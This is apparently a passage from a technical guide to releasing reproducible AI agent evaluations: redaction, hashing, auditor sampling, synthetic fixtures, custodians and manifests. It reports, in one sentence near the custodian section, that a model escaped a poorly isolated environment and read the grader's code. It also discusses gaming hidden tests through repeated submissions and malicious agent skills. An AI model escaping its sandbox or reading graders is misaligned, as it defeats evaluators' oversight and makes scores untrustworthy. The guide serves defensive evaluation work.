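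*NovaFabric* (2026), which seals records of agent runs, points to chameleon hashes as another approach. Whoever holds a secret key can change the content behind a chameleon hash without changing the hash. The keyholder can therefore erase content cleanly, but could also replace inconvenient evidence.

### Verdicts that change after redaction

Redaction can break rescoring when the evaluator uses a field that the team redacted. Suppose the retailer's rubric requires the agent to quote the correct ticket number. A parser that looks for six digits will not recognise `TICKET_1` and may fail the run without reporting an error. If the team removes the number entirely, a judge can't check whether the agent quoted it correctly.

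*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much worse a judge performs when it can't see the evidence. The judge looked for unsupported passages in AI-written answers. It found 67% of the passages human annotators had marked when it didn't have the source text, and 91% when it did. Under another rule for matching the text it flagged to the annotators' passages, the gap disappeared (95% without the source and 92% with it), but that rule favours a judge that quotes a lot of text without locating the error.

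Results for agent trajectories are more mixed and appear to depend on the judge. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) replaced every raw tool output with a placeholder and had two judges score the records again. On 1,151 trajectories, the main judge separated good runs from bad ones about as well as before, with a change of +0.023 (interval −0.030 to +0.079). A smaller judge did worse, with a change of −0.047 (interval −0.089 to −0.005).

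The main judge's result is only partly reassuring, because the redacted records still contained the agent's own account of its work. The paper warns that the judge may be relying on this account.

The retailer can test its own redactions by scoring the original and redacted trajectories with the same evaluator. If it may publish the confidential runs with the identifying details replaced, the results might look like this:

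| Verdict on the original | Redacted version passes | Redacted version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Fail | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 87 | 63 | 150 |

The pass rate falls from 60% to 58%, but 15 of the 150 verdicts change. The retailer should list all 15, because someone studying a particular failure needs to know whether the redaction caused it. The retailer should also score the originals a second time, because the evaluator is a judging model and its verdicts can vary between runs. If that changes four verdicts, redaction probably accounts for most of the 15.

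Outsiders could then rescore all 600 runs instead of 450, and should expect a score of 71.5% instead of 72%. They can reproduce the verdicts on the redacted versions, but have to trust the retailer for the verdicts on the originals. The database check the retailer was considering would avoid this problem if it compares only order numbers and amounts. If the retailer applies the same pseudonyms to the trajectories and the final database, the check should return the same verdicts on the redacted runs as on the originals.

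### How much four projects released

Syed and Silaghi (2026), in *Pollard*, present software that records an agent's steps and can replay the stored results. Xu, He and Fung (2026), in *REDACT*, try to publish useful trajectories without revealing the expert procedures that an agent followed. Together with Nguyen and Santos-Grueiro, they show how widely practices differ:

| Work | Released | Withheld or removed |
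|---|---|---|
| Syed and Silaghi | Summaries, digests of private records | Licensed prompts, provider transcripts |
| Nguyen | 5,024 rows of results and measurements | Prompts, outputs, patches, error text |
| Xu and colleagues | Rewritten trajectories | Most protected formulas, thresholds and methods |
| Santos-Grueiro | Model responses, scoring code, synthetic programs | Credentials, provider metadata and, in one study, prompts |

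An outsider who gains access to one of Syed and Silaghi's private files can use its digest to confirm that it is the file behind the summary, but the digest is of little use without that access. This limitation matters most in their first study of hosted models, in which 128 of 162 trials ended in compatibility errors. Syed and Silaghi blame problems such as providers' limits on tool definitions. They may well be right, but outsiders can't check the diagnosis without the transcripts.

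Nguyen's rows are more useful for statistics. Each has 29 columns, including the outcome, duration, token counts and how the run ended. A script applies the kit's decision rule to the public rows, and in Nguyen's own check, all 104 quantities compared matched the registered results. The rows identify the tasks only by codes such as dev-001, because the competition behind the tasks forbids redistributing its data.

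Outsiders can't rescore these runs, however, because the rows contain no patches. In 93% of the small model's unsolved runs on the main machine, the agent submitted a patch that the tests rejected. Tests in other benchmarks often reject correct patches, so these are the patches a reader would most want to see. Nguyen tested the evaluator with reference patches and empty ones, which rules out some faults but not overly narrow tests. Some of the secrecy is temporary, since the competition was still running when Nguyen wrote the paper. Nguyen plans to release the baseline agent and the requests from one experiment on 3 December 2026.

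Xu and colleagues give the best evidence that a trajectory can reveal a commercial secret. They measured how many steps of 75 specialised tasks other agents completed correctly. Without help the agents averaged 68.0%, and with the owner's private instructions 76.5%. With instructions that a model had extracted from the raw trajectories, they reached 73.5%. The trajectories therefore gave away

$$\frac{73.5-68.0}{76.5-68.0} \approx 65\%$$

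of the advantage. After Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the trajectories, the same attack yielded 67.5%, slightly below the score without any help.

Whoever redacts a commercial secret needs to know exactly what the secret is. The rewriting model works from a list of protected items, such as formulas and thresholds, which another model compiles from the private instructions. In a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, rewriting without this list still gave away 52% of the advantage, while rewriting with it gave away none.

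The rewritten trajectories kept 91.0% to 96.6% of the audit evidence, which Xu and colleagues define as final answers, tool names, paths used by the checker and required data fields. The rewriting removed 70.6% of the protected items. Leaving the other 29.4% may be acceptable for a set of expert rules, because a competitor who recovers a few of them gains little, but it would be unacceptable for passwords or patients' names. The audit figures measure only which fields survive, so they can't replace a comparison of verdicts before and after redaction.

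The system also inserts harmless extra actions, such as a check of the software environment, into some trajectories so that the owner can later recognise models trained on them. This feature doesn't belong in a reproducibility package, because a trajectory with invented actions is no longer an accurate record of the run. Labelling those actions would restore the record's accuracy but also show copiers what to delete.

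Santos-Grueiro's package is the best model for the retailer, because it keeps what the evaluator needs. Outsiders can rescore all 528 responses from the study's main controlled test without credentials or a network connection. The archive of a larger exploratory study omits prompts, provider metadata, secrets and local paths, but it contains the 11,520 responses. Keeping the responses was easier for Santos-Grueiro than it would be for the retailer, since the study used only synthetic programs and no personal data.

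### What a hash cannot prove

A matching hash proves that a file is the same as the one someone hashed earlier, but not that its contents are accurate. If the retailer had invented a transcript and then published a commitment to it, an auditor would still find that the two matched. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of one company's AI system, says that the checksums in its own package protect the identity of files, but not their factual correctness or anyone's anonymity.

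According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a commitment shows that a record existed in a particular form by the time of the commitment. The retailer could therefore replace a transcript any time before it publishes the commitment. If the retailer runs the log itself, readers still have to trust the retailer. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that the hashes of its protocol don't prove when the researchers wrote the protocol. Syed and Silaghi likewise require someone outside the system to hold the final digest, because an operator who controls both the records and the digest can replace them together.

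Omissions are harder to detect than alterations. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in an agent's records. Hash-chaining the log kept by the agent's own harness revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. *Mandato* claims that auditors can verify its log's completeness without trusting the operator. That can hold for entries deleted later, but not for actions that were never logged.

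Publishing everything would settle many of these doubts, but the retailer can't publish its customers' tickets. It can show some of them to an auditor who agrees to keep them secret. The retailer first publishes commitments to all 150 confidential transcripts, together with their verdicts. The auditor then picks 20 at random, and the retailer discloses those. Suppose the retailer reported passes for 15 runs whose transcripts clearly show failures. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

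$$1-\frac{\binom{135}{20}}{\binom{150}{20}} \approx 90\%.$$

The fraction is the chance that all 20 transcripts come from the 135 honest ones. The 130 transcripts outside the sample remain private, and the retailer can't choose which ones the auditor sees. The auditor can also compare each original with its redacted version to check that the retailer removed only what the log lists. Transcripts the retailer invented entirely would still pass all these checks, and the auditor would need the model provider's records to expose them.

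## Replacing data that cannot be redistributed

An auditor can check the stored transcripts of the retailer's 30 confidential tasks, but a team that wants to run an agent on those tasks needs the customers' tickets. If the retailer is not allowed to publish the tickets, even in redacted form, it can supply invented tickets in the same format or have someone who is allowed to see the real ones run other teams' agents on them. For data that outsiders can get elsewhere, the retailer can publish a reference that says exactly where to get the data and how to check it.

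### The part of the score that outsiders can rerun

Suppose the retailer also tests a cheaper agent, once per task. It solves 54 of the 90 shareable tasks (60%) and 12 of the 30 withheld tasks (40%). The headline score is

$$\frac{54+12}{90+30} = \frac{66}{120} = 55\%.$$

As with rescoring, the retailer should report the two groups of tasks separately, because outsiders can rerun only the group that scored 60%. From that score alone, they can only place the headline score between 45% (no withheld task solved) and 70% (all solved).

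Agents can also rank differently on the shareable tasks than on the full set. An agent that solves 50 shareable tasks and 20 withheld ones scores 58.3% overall, ahead of a second agent's 55%. On the shareable tasks alone, the first agent scores 55.6% and the second scores 60%.

Adding 30 invented tickets does not reproduce the headline result. If the cheaper agent solves 24 of them, its total is 78 of 120, or 65%. That score is not directly comparable to the 55%, even though both are out of 120, because a quarter of the tasks are different.

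### References and reconstruction scripts

References work if outsiders can lawfully get the data themselves. Nobody outside the retailer can get the tickets, but the agent's tools also search a supplier's manual, which anyone may download and only the supplier may distribute. The reference might look like this, with invented entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The supplier's download page |
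| Version | Returns manual, edition 7, March 2026 |
| Record | Section 4.2 |
| Hash of the download | sha256:51ce… |
| Hash of the extracted text | sha256:e08a… |
| Terms | Free to download, no redistribution, checked on 5 June 2026 |
| Script | Checks the file, extracts the section, converts it for the mock shop |

The script needs a hash of the download and a hash of the extracted text. If the download doesn't match its hash, the user has a different edition. If the download matches but the extracted text doesn't, the fault is in the extraction, perhaps because of a newer version of the extraction software.

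*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a document in its package only if the licence permits redistribution. For other documents, it provides source identifiers, hashes and a script that rebuilds the data from a lawful copy. This matters because each of the paper's "receipts" ties an agent's claim to the exact passage that supports it, and nobody can check a receipt without the passage.

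A receipt gives a passage's start and end positions in characters, so a reconstruction script must also count characters. The euro sign in "€90" is one character but three bytes in UTF-8, so a script that counted bytes would cut every later passage in the wrong place. The hash of the extracted text would then not match the one in the receipt.

### Six layers in one release

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, had to combine data under many different terms. Their benchmark tests programs that detect malicious skills. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs to extend an agent. The benchmark draws on 13 public sources and contains 9,740 skills, of which 7,505 are malicious and 2,235 benign. The release has six layers:

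| Layer | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Sources, pinned revisions, labels, evidence, licences | Tracing each skill to its origin |
| Identity and audit | Hashes, label conflicts, groups of similar skills | Checking duplicates and exclusions |
| Skill text | Exact text of 9,735 skills, sanitised text of five | Reading the skills and running detectors |
| Evaluation | Test splits, detector settings, results | Repeating the experiments |
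| Redistributable files | Skills and packages that the terms allow others to republish | Running detectors directly |
| Reconstruction | Pinned revisions, record identifiers, instructions, checksums | Obtaining and checking everything else |

Wang and colleagues removed credentials from the five sanitised skills and state that the published texts differ from those in their experiments. This should have a tiny effect on the results. A detector with fixed rules can change its verdict on at most five skills. Even if all five were in the test on unfamiliar sources, which has 839 malicious skills, the detection rate would change by no more than 0.6 percentage points. The results of a detector that learns from examples could change slightly more, because its training text may differ too.

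The identity layer has two hashes for each skill, one of the exact content and one of a normalised version with uniform line endings and no trailing spaces or surplus blank lines. If an outsider's copy matches only the normalised hash, only the formatting has changed. Among the malicious skills, 7,562 texts were distinct by the exact hash and 7,539 by the normalised one, so formatting explains 23 apparent differences.

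Publishing the full packages is harder. For each source, Wang and colleagues release the most informative form that both its terms and their own safety policy allow. Seven sources permit redistribution of the files the team acquired. For three others, the team publishes only metadata and hashes. One of these three has a CC BY licence, which permits redistribution, so the obstacle was presumably safety. For MalSkillBench, which allows academic research only, the team provides an adapter, a script that converts files the user has obtained from the source. Two more sources had no malicious files in their public releases.

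These limits apply to the packages, but the text layer covers skills from every contributing source. That is convenient because the detectors in the study read only text, but it seems hard to justify for some sources. According to Wang and colleagues, the archive for *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents resist malicious skills, came without redistribution terms. A skill's text is part of its package, so terms that restrict the package would normally restrict the text too. A team that wants to copy this design should ask the owners for permission first.

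### How references fail

A reference can point to the correct source even when that source doesn't include the data. The public release of MaliciousAgentSkillsBench, one of the 13 sources, contains 98,380 rows of metadata. It lists 157 confirmed malicious skills but doesn't include their files. SkillLeakBench lists 83 malicious skills, also without files. Wang and colleagues recovered 236 of these 240 skills from copies that the original researchers supplied. Several members of Wang's team had co-written the SkillLeakBench study, which probably helped. Someone with the same references but no such contacts would have recovered none. The team has since published the text of the 186 skills that remain in the final benchmark.

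Some sources do not match their published descriptions. The SkillTrojan paper reports more than 3,000 skills with hidden malicious functions, but its official repository has three examples, only one of them malicious. Agent Skill Malware's description lists 350 records, but the pinned revision has 347. Skill-Inject has more test cases in the pinned revision (319) than in the paper (202). Pinning a revision preserves what the source contained on that day, which may differ from what its paper describes. Wang and colleagues therefore recorded both the reported and the acquired numbers, and did not make up records to fill the gaps.

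A reference needs the record identifier as well as the hash, because more than one record can have the same hash. Four AgentTrap records contain the same spreadsheet skill and so have the same hash, but two are labeled benign and two malicious. The labels probably depend on the task around the skill, which the hash doesn't cover. An outsider who searched by hash alone could pick a record with the wrong label.

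A source can also disappear. MalSkillBench supplies nearly half of the malicious skills, so if it were deleted, any study that needs full packages would lose much of its malicious data. While the source still exists, a team can ask its owner to let an archive keep a copy and release it if the original disappears.

Terms can also change. A free download may later require payment, or a new licence may forbid a use that the old one allowed. Wang and colleagues allow a change in terms to alter what they distribute for their benchmark, but not which skills belong to the frozen version. They require a new release to correct a label or a text. The retailer can follow the same rules, and the date in its reference shows which terms it relied on.

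Even when a source's terms of use stay the same, they can give people unequal access. A university group can use MalSkillBench's files for research, while a company's security team may not be allowed to. Other sources charge a fee or approve each user. A package should list who can use the data each reference points to, because "available on request" may mean that only well-connected researchers can check the result.

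### Building and labelling synthetic fixtures

A synthetic fixture is invented data in the format of the real data. The retailer can build one in four steps:

1. Write a schema that lists each field, its permitted values and its links to other data. A ticket has a six-digit number, a name, an email address, a date and a complaint, and every order it mentions must exist in the shop's database.
2. Fill the fields with a generator that starts from a recorded seed.
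3. Add edge cases by hand, such as a refund request on the last permitted day, a customer with two identical orders, a name with an accent, and a ticket that gives no order number.
4. Work out the correct outcome of each task from the shop's policy.

Replacing real values can easily break links between tables. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) cites a study reporting two problems in an early anonymised release of BEAVER, a benchmark built on private company databases. The release contained duplicates of supposedly unique identifiers, and some questions had no reference query. The retailer's generator should therefore create the customers and orders first and then write tickets about them.

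The package should include the generated tickets as well as the seed, since a later version of the generator may produce different data from the same seed. Nakajima tests his replay software on stored cases as well as random ones. A full run makes 3,300 random trials without a fixed seed. When the software fails in an important way, he stores the case under its own name so that others can repeat it.

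If a language model writes the complaints, it should be given the schema rather than the real tickets, because it may copy details from real tickets into the invented ones.

The fixture needs a label that nobody can mistake for a description of real data:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind | Synthetic, no real customers |
| Generator | Version 1.2, seed 77 |
| Contents | 24 generated tickets, 6 edge cases |
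| Purpose | Testing the software and the evaluator |
| Equivalence to the real tickets | Not tested |

The label "synthetic" belongs in the package's documentation, because an agent that reads it in a ticket may treat the task differently. Results from synthetic data need labels too. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, applies a method for judging records of agents' decisions to 140 synthetic scenarios and three public incidents. The records were 53.6% to 100% complete. Solozobov calls this range "implementation behaviour, not external validation", meaning that it shows the software ran as designed but doesn't show how complete real companies' records are.

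With the 30 invented tickets, an outsider can check that the software installs, the tools respond and the evaluator tells a correct refund from a wrong one, but can't reproduce the cheaper agent's 40% on the withheld tasks. Hu and colleagues distinguish between testing the software and reproducing the results in their package. An outsider can replay two recorded events to test the code that checks receipts, but the package doesn't include the full data for the 128 records behind one of the paper's main results. The documentation lists what an outsider would need for each result, which should keep readers from mistaking a successful replay for a reproduction of the 128-record result.

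In some evaluations, invented data are part of the official test. Zhuang and colleagues use fake credentials, simulated recipients and inactive web domains so that a successful attack on the agent harms nobody. An outsider who runs these tasks runs the same test as the researchers. The team also checks that the fixtures work and fixes any fault before counting a result, because a broken fake server could make it look as though the agent had resisted an attack.

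### Testing equivalence

Data in the same format can differ greatly in difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained a text-based detector that wrongly flagged 9.4% of benign skills when its training and test data came from the same sources, and 62.4% when the test skills came from unfamiliar sources. Wording also affects difficulty. In one family of tasks in Argo-Bench, the agent has to cut a budget for courier bonuses. A hint that explained what the bonuses were for and mentioned that some useful experimental data existed raised the average score from 18.5 to 61.7 out of 100. If the retailer's invented customers explain their problems more clearly than real ones do, the invented tickets could be far too easy.

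The retailer can test this by running several agents on both sets, five times per task. The results might be:

| Agent | 30 real tickets | 30 invented tickets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 72% | +12 |
| B | 56% | 70% | +14 |
| C | 52% | 60% | +8 |
| D | 46% | 62% | +16 |
| E | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| F | 34% | 46% | +12 |

If the retailer had decided in advance to accept gaps of up to five points, the invented tickets would fail, because scores on them average 12 points higher than on the real ones. The ranking is the same except that C and D swap places, and their scores are close enough on both sets that the swap could be chance.

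Since the gap is fairly stable, an outsider could still use the invented tickets to estimate how a new agent would do on the real ones. With $n$ agents, an average gap of $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of $s$ between the gaps, the gap for a similar new agent should lie within

$$\bar d \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

The multiplier $t$ is 2.57 for six agents, from standard tables. With $\bar d$ = 12 and $s$ = 2.8, the 95% range is 12 ± 8 points.

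Suppose the cheaper agent, which was not among the six, solves 52% of the invented tickets. Its estimated score on the real ones is 40%, with a range of 32% to 48%. Combining this with its 60% on the shareable tasks gives an overall estimate of 55%, with a range of 53% to 57%. The range is narrow because the withheld tasks are only a quarter of the total. This estimates the headline score rather than reproducing it, and it assumes that the new agent resembles the six in the table. An agent that handles confusing messages unusually well would do better on the real tickets than estimated.

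The retailer should also compare how each agent fails on real and invented tickets. Agent A failed 60 of its 150 runs on real tickets and 42 on invented ones. Suppose it misunderstood what the customer wanted in 27 of the 60 failures but in only four of the 42. The invented tickets would hardly test whether the agent understands customers, and correcting the score by 12 points would not change that. Someone who used them to improve the agent might work on the wrong problem.

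Only people with access to the real tickets can do this comparison, so outsiders have to trust the published table or ask an auditor to repeat the runs. The retailer should also repeat the comparison periodically with newer agents, since the gap may change as agents improve.

### A second simulated world

Tomitsuka and colleagues used simulated data for Argo-Bench from the start because real company databases are too sensitive to release. The benchmark has 210 tasks set at an invented food delivery platform in New York City. The agent searches a database of 235 tables and about 7.5 billion rows, then takes actions such as banning accounts or forecasting costs. The grader compares these actions with facts from the simulation that are left out of the database, such as which couriers stole orders.

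The team released the database of one simulated world, along with the tasks, the agent's code and three complete reference solutions. It ran the paper's experiments in a second world, which the same simulator generated from a private seed. It also withheld the simulator and the graders, so that nobody can get the answers and have an agent memorise them. An outsider's run produces a file of the agent's actions, which the team scores on a "best-effort basis". The public leaderboard uses only the private world.

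The paper says that rerunning the released code repeats the procedure in a "sibling world" and won't reproduce the paper's exact numbers. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 59.5 points in the private world. If an outsider ran it in the public world and it scored 56, the difference could come from chance, a change in the model, or differences between the two worlds.

The two worlds are much more likely to be equivalent than the retailer's two sets of tickets, because they were generated by the same simulator with the same settings. The public world has 7.54 billion rows and the private one 7.49 billion. Customers, couriers and restaurants have different identifiers in each world, and the 15 tasks that name a particular courier, shop or promotion code use names picked from the public world by the same rule. Still, similar databases don't guarantee similar scores. The paper's confidence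 intervals don't show whether scores would differ between the worlds, because every task used the same world and each model had one run per task at each setting. Tomitsuka and colleagues could settle the question by running several models in both worlds and publishing both sets of scores.

Neither simulated world is necessarily equivalent to a real company. Simulated costs and earnings per delivery are within 5% of the city's published figures in 13 of 16 quarterly comparisons, but matching averages doesn't ensure that unusual cases are realistic. The databases are also cleaner than real ones, with no abandoned tables or conflicting figures. The consultants who advised the team called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems. Tomitsuka and colleagues therefore offer Argo-Bench for comparing agents, not for estimating how well they would do at a real company.

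Many restaurants in the simulation have the names of real businesses. The team didn't want to publish invented fraud under a real name, so it gave every shop with a fraudulent role a fictional name in the released world. It chose names that read like those of real New York restaurants, because an agent might otherwise have found the fraudulent shops by their odd names.

### Running outsiders' agents on the real data

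A custodian is an organisation that holds data it may not publish and runs other people's code on them. An outsider would first get the agent working on the invented tickets, then send the scaffold and model settings to the custodian. The custodian runs the agent on the 30 real tickets, applies the retailer's evaluator and reports how many tasks the agent solved. If the cheaper agent solves 12 again, the outsider can add this to the 54 shareable tasks and get 55%. A result of 10 or 14 would also be consistent with the original, given how much agents' results vary between runs.

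| Option | What the outsider runs | Can it reproduce the 55%? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The real data, from a lawful copy | Yes, if such a copy exists | The source or its terms may change |
| Synthetic fixture | Invented data | No, but it may allow an estimate | Its difficulty may differ |
| Custodian | The real data, at a distance | Yes | The outsider can't inspect the run |

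In the retailer's case, only a custodian could reproduce the headline result. Tomitsuka and colleagues provide part of that service. They keep the graders and score what outsiders submit, but the outsiders run their agents themselves on public data.

The custodian has to assume that a submitted agent could leak the tickets, carelessly or deliberately, so it should isolate the agent from the internet as far as possible and return only the total. Isolation can fail. While Tomitsuka and colleagues were developing Argo-Bench, one model escaped a poorly isolated environment and read the grader's code.

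Hosted models are a particular problem because the agent sends the text of each ticket to the model's provider. The retailer's contract may cover only the provider of model X. The custodian could then accept only agents that use that provider or an open-weight model on the custodian's own machines. Outsiders could check the retailer's result but might not be able to test the competing model that interests them most.

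Even total scores can reveal the verdict on each task if outsiders can submit as often as they like. Someone could submit agents that each attempt a single task, then use the verdicts to tune an agent to the hidden test. The custodian should limit the number of submissions, record all of them and publish the count beside each score.

Outsiders also have to trust the custodian to use the right tickets and the right evaluator. A retailer that acts as its own custodian has an interest in the result, so an independent organisation is a better choice. The custodian can also run the 90 shareable tasks, and anyone can compare those results with their own. The arrangement lasts only as long as somebody pays for the staff and the machines. The package should therefore state the price, the usual waiting time and the date until which the custodian has agreed to accept submissions.

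## Assembling and testing the package

The retailer now has a folder of verdicts, trajectories, code and records. Someone who downloads it needs to know what each file is for, whether the files are intact and which kinds of rerun they allow. The retailer can put this information in a manifest, a machine-readable list of the package's parts with their versions and hashes.

### The manifest

One entry might look like this:

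```
file:        verdicts.csv
contents:    600 verdicts, one per run
sha256:      41d7...
needed for:  recomputation, rescoring, fresh rerun
```

The table shortens the whole manifest, with invented entries, and marks what each operation requires:

| Field | Entry | Recomputation | Rescoring | Fresh rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Version 1.0, commit c3f08a… | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verdicts | 600 rows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
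| Analysis script | Version 1.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trajectories | 450 public, commitments for the other 150 | No | Yes | No |
| Final databases | 450 files | No | For a database check | No |
| Evaluator | Judge's snapshot, prompt, rubric, parser | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks | 90 complaints with their shop data | No | No | Yes |
| Model record | model-x-2026-05-12, settings, access dates | No | No | Yes |
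| Scaffold and runner | Run from commit 7be21d… | No | No | Yes |
| Seeds and settings | One record for each of the five passes | No | No | Yes |
| Environment lock | Image digest, lockfiles, resources | Part | Part | Yes |
| Selection record | Task pool, prompt versions, attempt log | No | No | No |

All three columns include the original verdicts because an outsider who rescores or reruns the agent needs them for comparison. Recomputation requires only the part of the environment lock that covers the analysis script, and rescoring also requires the part that covers the evaluator.

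The selection record is easy to forget because none of the three operations requires it, but readers need it to judge how the retailer arrived at the 72%.

A manifest can't contain its own hash, because adding the hash would change the file. The retailer should print the manifest's hash in the report that announces the 72%, so that readers can tell if someone later replaces both the package and its manifest.

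### Freeze records and replay classes

Zhong and colleagues link a similar record to every run they report. Most of the 13 items in this freeze record have counterparts in the retailer's manifest, such as the model, the image digest, the evaluator's version and the seed policy. The record also includes the version of the parser that turns the model's text into actions, and a label for the operating setting, such as an undisturbed or heavily loaded system.

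A record for each run is worthwhile when a release mixes many models and conditions, as theirs does, because a reader can pick any result and see what produced it. The retailer used one configuration throughout, so it needs only the manifest and a short record for each pass. Unlike the 13 items, its manifest includes access dates, limits on memory and processor time, and the text of the prompt template rather than only a hash.

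Zhong and colleagues also assign each kind of task a replay class, which states how much of a run others can repeat. The last column translates the classes roughly into the operations used here:

| Class | Tasks | What the release freezes | Nearest operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Small browser exercises (MiniWoB++) | Summary statistics, settings for collecting them | Comparing statistics |
| R1 | Web tasks (WebArena Verified) | Recorded events, evaluator, browser session settings | Rescoring |
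| R2 | Code repairs | Repository or snapshot, task details, evaluator | Restoring the starting state and testing a patch |

The classes are useful because "replayable" could otherwise mean any of the three. They also show that the evidence is uneven, since 804 of the 930 results that the paper relies on (86%) come from MiniWoB++, and most of the results therefore belong to the class with the least to replay. For the web tasks, replay took 6.45 milliseconds on average, compared with about seven seconds for live execution. Replay is therefore a very quick check, but 6.45 milliseconds is far too short for a new call to a language model, so R1 replay cannot replace a fresh rerun.

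### Why the released commit may not have produced the results

The retailer's manifest lists two commits. A commit's hash depends on every file in the repository and on the history before it. If the retailer deletes a stray password or corrects the instructions after the final pass, the published code gets a new hash, even if the agent's code is the same.

In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) use their benchmark, PAI-Bench, to test whether an agent keeps to an assigned identity, including its name, mission and values. They ran the main tests on 31 August 2026 from copies of the code fixed at particular commits. Release 1.0.0 points to commit 2178d49, but they explicitly don't claim that this commit produced the results. The release includes snapshots of the older source code with their hashes, but neutral labels replace the names of the original revisions, so outsiders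 can't look those revisions up.

This hardly affects recomputation or rescoring, which use the stored responses. But someone who reruns the agent from the released commit may be using code that differs from the original in ways they can't see. The retailer can reduce this uncertainty by publishing a list of the differences between its two commits. If the old history contains secrets, the retailer can instead publish a hash of each file in the old version. If 212 of 215 files have the same hash in both versions, for example, readers only have to ask about the other three.

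One experiment in the PAI-Bench paper is missing from the release because the researchers ran it later. Its data are provided with the preprint's source files. A manifest should therefore also list which published results the package covers.

### Existing formats

The retailer can use existing file formats for some of the package. Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), runs evaluations and writes logs that already hold much of what outsiders need. According to UK AISI's *Log Viewer*, the details shown include the dataset, the scorer and the code's git revision. Other software can read the logs too, such as a Transluce converter that extracts the task, model, messages and scores.

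UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* includes functions for recalculating the averages after someone corrects a score, while keeping the score's history. Inspect also logs changes that someone makes to the settings during an evaluation. A package that copied only the launch settings could therefore differ from the settings in use when the evaluation ended.

A log can also have the status "success" when some of its runs never finished. After a crash, a user can recover the log and have Inspect treat unfinished runs as terminated. If no runs then remain open, Inspect marks the log as a success. An outsider should therefore count the completed runs instead of relying on the status. For a folder of logs, Inspect can write a manifest that pairs each file name with the log's header. The documentation doesn't mention file hashes, so the retailer would have to add them.

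Every Eval Ever is a shared format for results from different evaluation programs. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how evaluators can display a score on a model's page with a link to the full record. Drupal, a website software project, plans to use the format to record the versions of the model, harness, dataset, rubric and judge. *Evaluation Cards* combines such records with information about models and benchmarks, and rates four signals, including reproducibility. It revealed systematic gaps in reporting when applied to 101,843 results.

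OpenTelemetry provides standard names for the events in a running system, including calls to models and tools. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) examines one example trace for each of six ways of recording agents. From the OpenTelemetry trace, a reader could fully recover three of seven kinds of information: the inputs, the operator's identity and the action. The state after the action was missing. The traces were handmade illustrations, so they don't show what a well-configured system would record. But if the retailer's traces also lacked the state after the action, the retailer would need to store the final databases separately.

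Two more general formats could complete the package. Croissant describes machine learning datasets, including their files and fields, and would suit the 90 public tasks. RO-Crate describes a whole folder of research files and how they relate. Neither can supply information that the retailer failed to record.

### A test on a clean machine

The people who built a package are poorly suited to test it, because their computers already have the passwords, downloads and helper files that the instructions may leave out. The retailer should give the package to someone who did not work on it, along with an empty machine and the written instructions. The tester must write down where they got stuck before asking the builders anything.

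The retailer fixes the tolerances before the test, so that nobody can loosen them after a disappointing result:

| Step | What the tester does | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Install | Follows the instructions | Every command works as written |
| Check the files | Computes each file's hash | All hashes match the manifest |
| Recompute | Runs the analysis script on the 600 verdicts | Exactly 72% overall, 76% on the public tasks |
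| Rescore | Runs the judge on 60 random public trajectories | At most three verdicts change |
| Rerun | Runs the agent once on 20 random public tasks | 12 to 18 successes, if the published average is 15 |

The empty machine should contain no valuable data or credentials, because even recomputing results can run other people's code. When a log uses a custom metric, Inspect may need to execute the task file that defines it, and UK AISI tells users to allow this only for logs they trust.

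A script could also pass the recomputation step by printing a stored table. To rule this out, the tester changes one failed verdict to a pass in a copy of the file. The script should now report 433 successes and 72.2%.

The tolerance for rescoring depends on how consistent the judge is. Suppose the retailer had the judge grade the same trajectories repeatedly and found that 2% of the verdicts changed from one time to the next. In a sample of 60, the tester should expect 1.2 changes, and the chance of more than three is

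$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{3}\binom{60}{j}(0.02)^j(0.98)^{60-j} \approx 3\%.$$

A sound package would therefore rarely fail the test. If a setup fault changed 10% of the verdicts, the test would catch it about 86% of the time.

This tolerance applies only to the retailer's own judge. In PAI-Bench, Zhao and Zhao had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 grade the same 768 responses on a five-step scale. The two models gave the same grade to only 371 (48%), and Claude's average was 12.5 points lower. A tester who used a different judge because the original was unavailable could easily mistake such a gap for a fault in the package.

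The fresh rerun needs a much wider tolerance. One pass through the retailer's 120 tasks has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, which grows to about 7.6 points for 20 tasks. The published average for those 20 tasks comes from five passes and has some error of its own, so the difference between the two has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{7.6^2+\frac{7.6^2}{5}} \approx 8.3 \text{ points.}$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 16 points, or slightly more than three tasks out of 20. A rerun of this size can't confirm the published score, and a real decline of ten points could easily go undetected. It does show that the tasks load, the tools respond and the evaluator returns plausible verdicts. It would also reveal a serious fault such as a missing tool definition. If the budget allows, the tester can run all 90 public tasks, which narrows the tolerance.

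### DeputyBench's first package

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) describes a test much like this one, including what went wrong. The benchmark checks whether an agent in a company respects permissions. In one task, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400, and whether it should do so depends on when a lower approval limit takes effect. Each task runs in a simulated company made of five to seven containers, so much can fail during installation.

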